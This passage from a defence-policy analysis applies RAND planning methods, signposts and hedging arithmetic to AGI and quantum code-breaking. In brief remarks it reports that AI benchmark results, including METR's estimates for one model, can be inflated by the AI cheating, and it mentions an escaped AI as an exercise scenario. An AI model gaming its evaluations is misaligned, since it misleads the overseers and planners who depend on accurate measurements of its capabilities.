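Dewar and colleagues also offer a test for deciding which actions can wait. Planners ask whether they would get warning that an assumption was failing, and whether the warning would leave time to respond. If they would get no warning, they ask whether they could respond quickly enough afterwards. Applied to four assumptions in current plans, with rough judgements about the times, the test gives these results:

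| Assumption | Likely warning | Time the response takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot read recorded messages | Perhaps none, because a state would hide the machine | 5 to 20 years | Act now |
| Forces can learn to use far better AI once it exists | A few years | About 10 years | Act now |
| Skilled analysts will stay scarce | A few years, because companies sell AI openly | About a year to cut recruitment | Wait |
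| Submarines will stay hidden | Little, if the advance is in software | Decades for a new class of boat | Act now, by researching how rivals might find them |

The second and third rows both concern the arrival of AGI, but they lead to opposite conclusions because a ministry needs different amounts of time to respond in each case. A better forecast of AGI would therefore do little to change either result.

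The method depends on people noticing what they take for granted, which is difficult for those who wrote the plan. It also normally leaves out combinations of failures, because ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. Dewar and colleagues advise examining each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. They concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test.

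### Testing a plan against hundreds of futures

In robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and others at RAND, analysts run a computer model of a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They find out what the failures have in common, then change the plan and run the model again.

Lempert and colleagues tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan in this way. The plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures, meaning it cost at least 20% more than expected. Most failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than planners expected. The analysts then kept the plan's early investments but added a check every five years, with extra spending if the gap between supply and demand had grown too large. This reduced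 the failures to about 30. The result is good evidence for building reviews into a long plan, though it comes from a model of water supply in which the gap was always detected and the agency always acted.

RAND researchers have also applied the method to defence. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to plan a mix of munitions, and *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended it to the US Air Force. Both studies come from the organisation that developed the method.

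An example with invented figures shows how planners could compare AGI plans without knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose that a ministry needs ten years to put AGI to good use, that a rival needs between two and ten, and that AGI may arrive in any year from 2028 to 2046. Counting in whole years, 19 arrival dates and 9 rival adoption times give 171 possible futures. A plan fails if the rival is ready more than three years before the ministry. If the ministry begins only when AGI arrives, it fails whenever the rival needs six years or less, whatever the arrival date, which is 95 of the 171 futures. If it begins in 2026, it fails in only six, all with AGI arriving by 2030 and the rival adopting it within four years.

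The counts are not probabilities, because the grid gives 2028 the same weight as 2046. The method's main weakness here is its assumption that preparations made before AGI would suit the AGI that arrives. For quantum code-breaking, engineers have formulas that link qubits, error rates and the time needed to break a key, but there is no agreed formula linking AGI to the outcome of a war. Repeated runs cannot make up for a poor model of that link.

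But even a rough model can expose an assumption that determines the result. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, and estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. A ministry's estimate of what AGI would save on staff could depend just as heavily on one assumption, such as that the law will still require a person to approve each strike.

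### Planning for the forecast to be wrong

Danzig calls planning across a range of scenarios good practice but expects it to fail too. He advises planners to keep improving forecasts but to buy equipment on the assumption that the forecasts will be wrong. He recommends deciding faster but leaving some choices until late, making factories able to switch products, preferring adaptable equipment, building more things to last a short time, and encouraging competing designs.

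The argument for faster decisions draws on the Iraq war. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths there between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008, and every major type was known by 2005. The Pentagon still took more than two years to act on requests for vehicles that could withstand them. Officials had reasonable objections, such as the vehicles' tendency to tip over, but Danzig criticises how long it took to settle them. A force facing an AI-designed attack on its networks might have only days to respond.

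Most of this advice suits AI well. A navy can order a ship's hull now and choose its computers shortly before delivery. It can also buy cheap drones that it expects to replace in five years and write contracts that let it change AI suppliers. The advice is harder to follow with encryption, because allies that use competing designs can be unable to communicate. Danzig favours diversity among allies' equipment, but for encryption a sensible compromise is to agree on one method and keep a second ready. Submarines are also difficult. Nobody would build a nuclear-powered boat to last ten years, and Danzig accepts that a country cannot buy a hundred different navies and let most of them fail, as an investor can with shares.

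### RAND's advice on AGI

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues applied this body of work to AGI. They want planners to prepare for AGI as they would for a war over Taiwan, which needs a plan because it is plausible and serious and governments would be unprepared for it, whatever its exact probability. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance, so Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how AGI's timing would change under different investments or treaties.

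The four researchers ask for strategies that are flexible, adaptive and robust, the same three qualities that Davis set out in 2012, and they cite Danzig. Their advice is therefore best read as a continuation of RAND's tradition, and adds little independent support for that tradition. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

The main argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AI that transforms the economy arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with more coherent plans could pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing laboratories, skilled staff and monitoring, which it could use anyway.

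Sarma and colleagues then present objections to their own argument. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for a present one. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and restrict the defensive use of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Taken to extremes, the argument from unequal consequences would justify almost any precaution. They conclude that governments should prefer actions that work reasonably well across many possible futures. This principle settles the question for inexpensive measures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, but not for expensive ones.

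They also match different policies to different kinds of evidence:

| Policy | What should prompt it |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Nothing; start now and continue |
| Support for research, computing and training | Nothing; stopping and starting is costly |
| Protection against dangerous capabilities | A demonstration that the capability exists, even before release |
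| Help for displaced workers | Measurable effects on jobs and wages, with the means of helping built in advance |
| Strict near-term safety rules, or a wait-and-see approach to the workforce | An explicit assumption that AGI is near, or far off, with regular reviews |

The third row matters most to a defence ministry. If protection should begin when a capability first exists, the ministry needs people with access to companies' unreleased models.

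### Signposts for AGI

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any scenario in which AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They warn against letting such signposts automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the top of tests meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. A signpost should therefore trigger a review, after which officials decide what to do.

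Eight months later, it is already hard to say whether AI has passed the first signpost. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to nearly seven working weeks, depending on how it counted cheating. On the second signpost, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research by August, but Sarma and colleagues do not say whether their 50% threshold applies to one company or the whole field. In April they also listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level, but by September AI was scoring 94% on it. A ministry that reviewed its signposts once a year would have missed the change.

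Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake. AGI signposts do badly on both counts, since benchmark scores can come from cheating and a company may gain from announcing that it has reached a threshold. A ministry can improve them by writing down in advance who will measure the result, how often the AI must succeed and whether cheating counts as failure. For example, "AI completes three-week software projects" could become "an independent tester finds that a model completes 120-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, with cheating counted as failure".

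### Signposts for quantum computing

Quantum signposts are easier to write because engineers can measure errors and count operations. Dewar and colleagues recommend watching for a technology's demonstration and then its fielding, because the usual gap between the two gives a rough timetable. No official body has published a set of signposts for code-breaking, but planners can assemble one from public targets and estimates.

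| Signpost | Source of the threshold | Position in late 2026 | Assumption to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 logical qubits perform 100,000 hard operations | US Department of Energy prize for the end of 2028 | Up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations | That code-breaking is more than ten years away |
| A fault-tolerant machine runs on 200 logical qubits | IBM's plan for 2029 | No company has delivered one | That old satellites can serve out their planned lives |
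| DARPA confirms that a company's machine works as designed | DARPA's test of whether utility scale is possible by 2033 | Six companies in the last stage | That quantum simulation will not affect new materials before 2046 |
| A design for breaking elliptic-curve keys needs under 100,000 qubits on an ordinary flat chip | A fifth of Google's March 2026 estimate | Just under 500,000 | That systems with exceptions can keep old encryption |

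The fourth signpost covers progress in mathematics, which a ministry would miss if it watched only the machines. A code-breaking machine would still be a long way off when the first signpost is reached, so reaching it would be a reason to review the dates but not a cause for alarm.

Companies choose which milestones to publish, so a ministry should assume that a rival may be a few years ahead of the public record. Published milestones are useful for decisions that depend on the date, such as when to replace a satellite. The ministry should protect long-lived secrets without waiting for any milestone.

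### A hedge that makes the exact probability irrelevant

Planners can often avoid an argument about probabilities by calculating how high the probability has to be. Suppose that AGI would cause an unprepared ministry a loss of 30, in billions of dollars, and that a hedge costing 2 would halve the loss. The hedge saves 15 if AGI arrives and nothing if it does not. It pays on average when:

probability × 15 > 2, so probability > 2/15, or about 13%

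At a 40% chance of AGI the expected saving is 6, and at 80% it is 12. Both are well above the cost, so choosing between the two estimates would not change this decision. The main survey forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2046 at between a third and a little over a half. The chance of every occupation being automated is lower, at about 15%, but still just above the threshold.

The probability can matter again if the other numbers change:

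| Change to the example | Saving if AGI arrives | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| The hedge lasts five years, and the ministry commits to buying it four times | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| The hedge prevents only a tenth of the loss | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The loss is 3,000 instead of 30 | 1,500 | 2 | 0.13% |

In the second row, whether to buy depends on the choice between 40% and 80%. This case is realistic for AI because chips and software age quickly, whereas a change of encryption should last for many years. A planner with a month to spare would therefore usually do better to spend it finding out how well a hedge works, and for how long, than refining the estimated date of AGI. The last row shows that a large enough loss can justify almost anything, as Sarma and colleagues warn, so the estimate of the loss deserves at least as much scrutiny as the forecast.

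The calculation only shows whether a hedge is worth having. A ministry that can afford only three of ten hedges must still rank them, and the probabilities matter for that ranking. Davis still thinks hedging is worth more than the last refinements to a plan for the expected future, and the first row shows why.

### When the two technologies arrive together

Planners who study AGI and quantum computing separately will probably misjudge the chance that both arrive and the chance that neither does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2046. If they are independent, the chance that neither arrives is 20% × 20%, or 4%.

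Now suppose practical quantum computers have a 90% chance of arriving if AGI does and a 40% chance if it does not. Their overall chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, which is still 80%. But the chance that neither arrives is now 0.2 × 60%, or 12%.

| By the end of 2046 | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 64% | 72% |
| Only AGI arrives | 16% | 8% |
| Only quantum computing arrives | 16% | 8% |
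| Neither arrives | 4% | 12% |

A link between the two technologies does not change how likely each is on its own, so two expert panels, each assessing one technology, would not notice it. There are good reasons to expect a link, since AI already helps to design quantum circuits, and a financial crash or a war over Taiwan could delay both technologies. The size of the link is unknown, and the 90% and 40% figures are only illustrations.

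Because of the link, money that a ministry spends on hedges that are useful only if at least one of the technologies arrives is three times as likely to be wasted as the separate forecasts imply. The chance that both arrive is also higher, and the ministry would then need its few good security engineers for both at once. News about one technology also changes the forecast for the other. In this example, if it became clear that AGI would not arrive by 2046, the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer would fall from 80% to 40%. Linked assumptions like these deserve an exception to the rule of studying one failed assumption at a time.

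### Objections to planning for AGI

Commanders may object that the money should go to the forces they have now, since a ship without spare parts is a certain problem and AGI is not. *Forsvarsanalysen 2025*, an annual assessment by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Skjelland, Glærum and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this objection. It finds that Norway's new defence plan has too little money for everything it promises by 2036, and that the plan's greatest weakness is that it gives priority to everything. It recommends first making the existing forces work, then filling gaps in what they can do, and only then making them larger.

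Skjelland and colleagues say that their order of priorities shows what matters most, not necessarily what to do first. They also normally look twenty years ahead. Some preparations are part of making today's forces work. Their report names secure communication as an understudied capability, and finding out where a force uses vulnerable encryption would be a good start. This argument fails for the most expensive proposals. A very large AI computing centre competes directly with ammunition for funding, and its supporters have to show that it is worth more.

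Dramatic futures may also crowd out likely ones. An escaped AI makes a more engaging exercise than a shortage of mechanics, and planners encourage this preference. Dewar and colleagues recommend vivid imagined worlds because people respond to them more creatively. Davis argues for considering shocks because each is unlikely but one of them will very probably happen. If there were ten unrelated shocks, each with a 10% chance over twenty years, the chance of at least one would be 65%. This justifies general preparation, such as reserves and the ability to change plans quickly, but it doesn't justify building a force around the most dramatic of the ten. A simple safeguard is to give equal staff time to a future in which AI improves slowly and the forces struggle to use it. Testing many futures also helps because it can reveal less dramatic ways for a plan to fail. The water agency's plan, for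 example, was vulnerable to a combination of moderate changes.

The third objection is that planning for AGI could help cause an arms race. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can shape what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet. If ministries plan publicly for AGI by 2035, companies will find it easier to raise money and rivals will feel pressed to hurry. Abbass and colleagues similarly note that a force built for pre-emptive strikes could provoke the threat it was meant to defeat. Generous and colleagues accept this danger in their proposal for many new means of retaliation.

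Ministries can reduce the risk by choosing hedges that threaten nobody, such as replacing encryption and learning to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Generous and colleagues also suggest agreements on whether states may attack one another's AI facilities in a war. Ministries can publish a range of dates and their planned reviews, rather than a single year that others might treat as a deadline. Even with these measures, a centre for discovering new weapons would not look defensive. Its supporters have to argue that rivals are already racing, and there is little public evidence for that.

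Finally, some people think planning for AGI is pointless because AGI would overturn any plan made before it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that events might overtake much of the preparation they recommend if AGI arrives within one to four years of early 2026, as some credible forecasters, including the heads of leading AI companies, expected. They call this a reason for urgency, but starting sooner would not help if AGI would make the preparations useless anyway.

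A better reply is that a future in which every plan is equally useless gives no reason to prefer one plan to another, so planners can set it aside and choose based on the futures where their choice matters. If there were a 30% chance that AGI, once it arrived, would make the hedge in the earlier example worthless, the hedge's average saving would fall from 15 to 10.5. The probability needed to justify it would rise from 13% to 19%, which is still below the main forecasts. The objection is stronger against commitments that are hard to undo, because AGI could make those worse than useless. A ministry that had promised its whole equipment budget up to 2050 would have no equipment money left to respond with.
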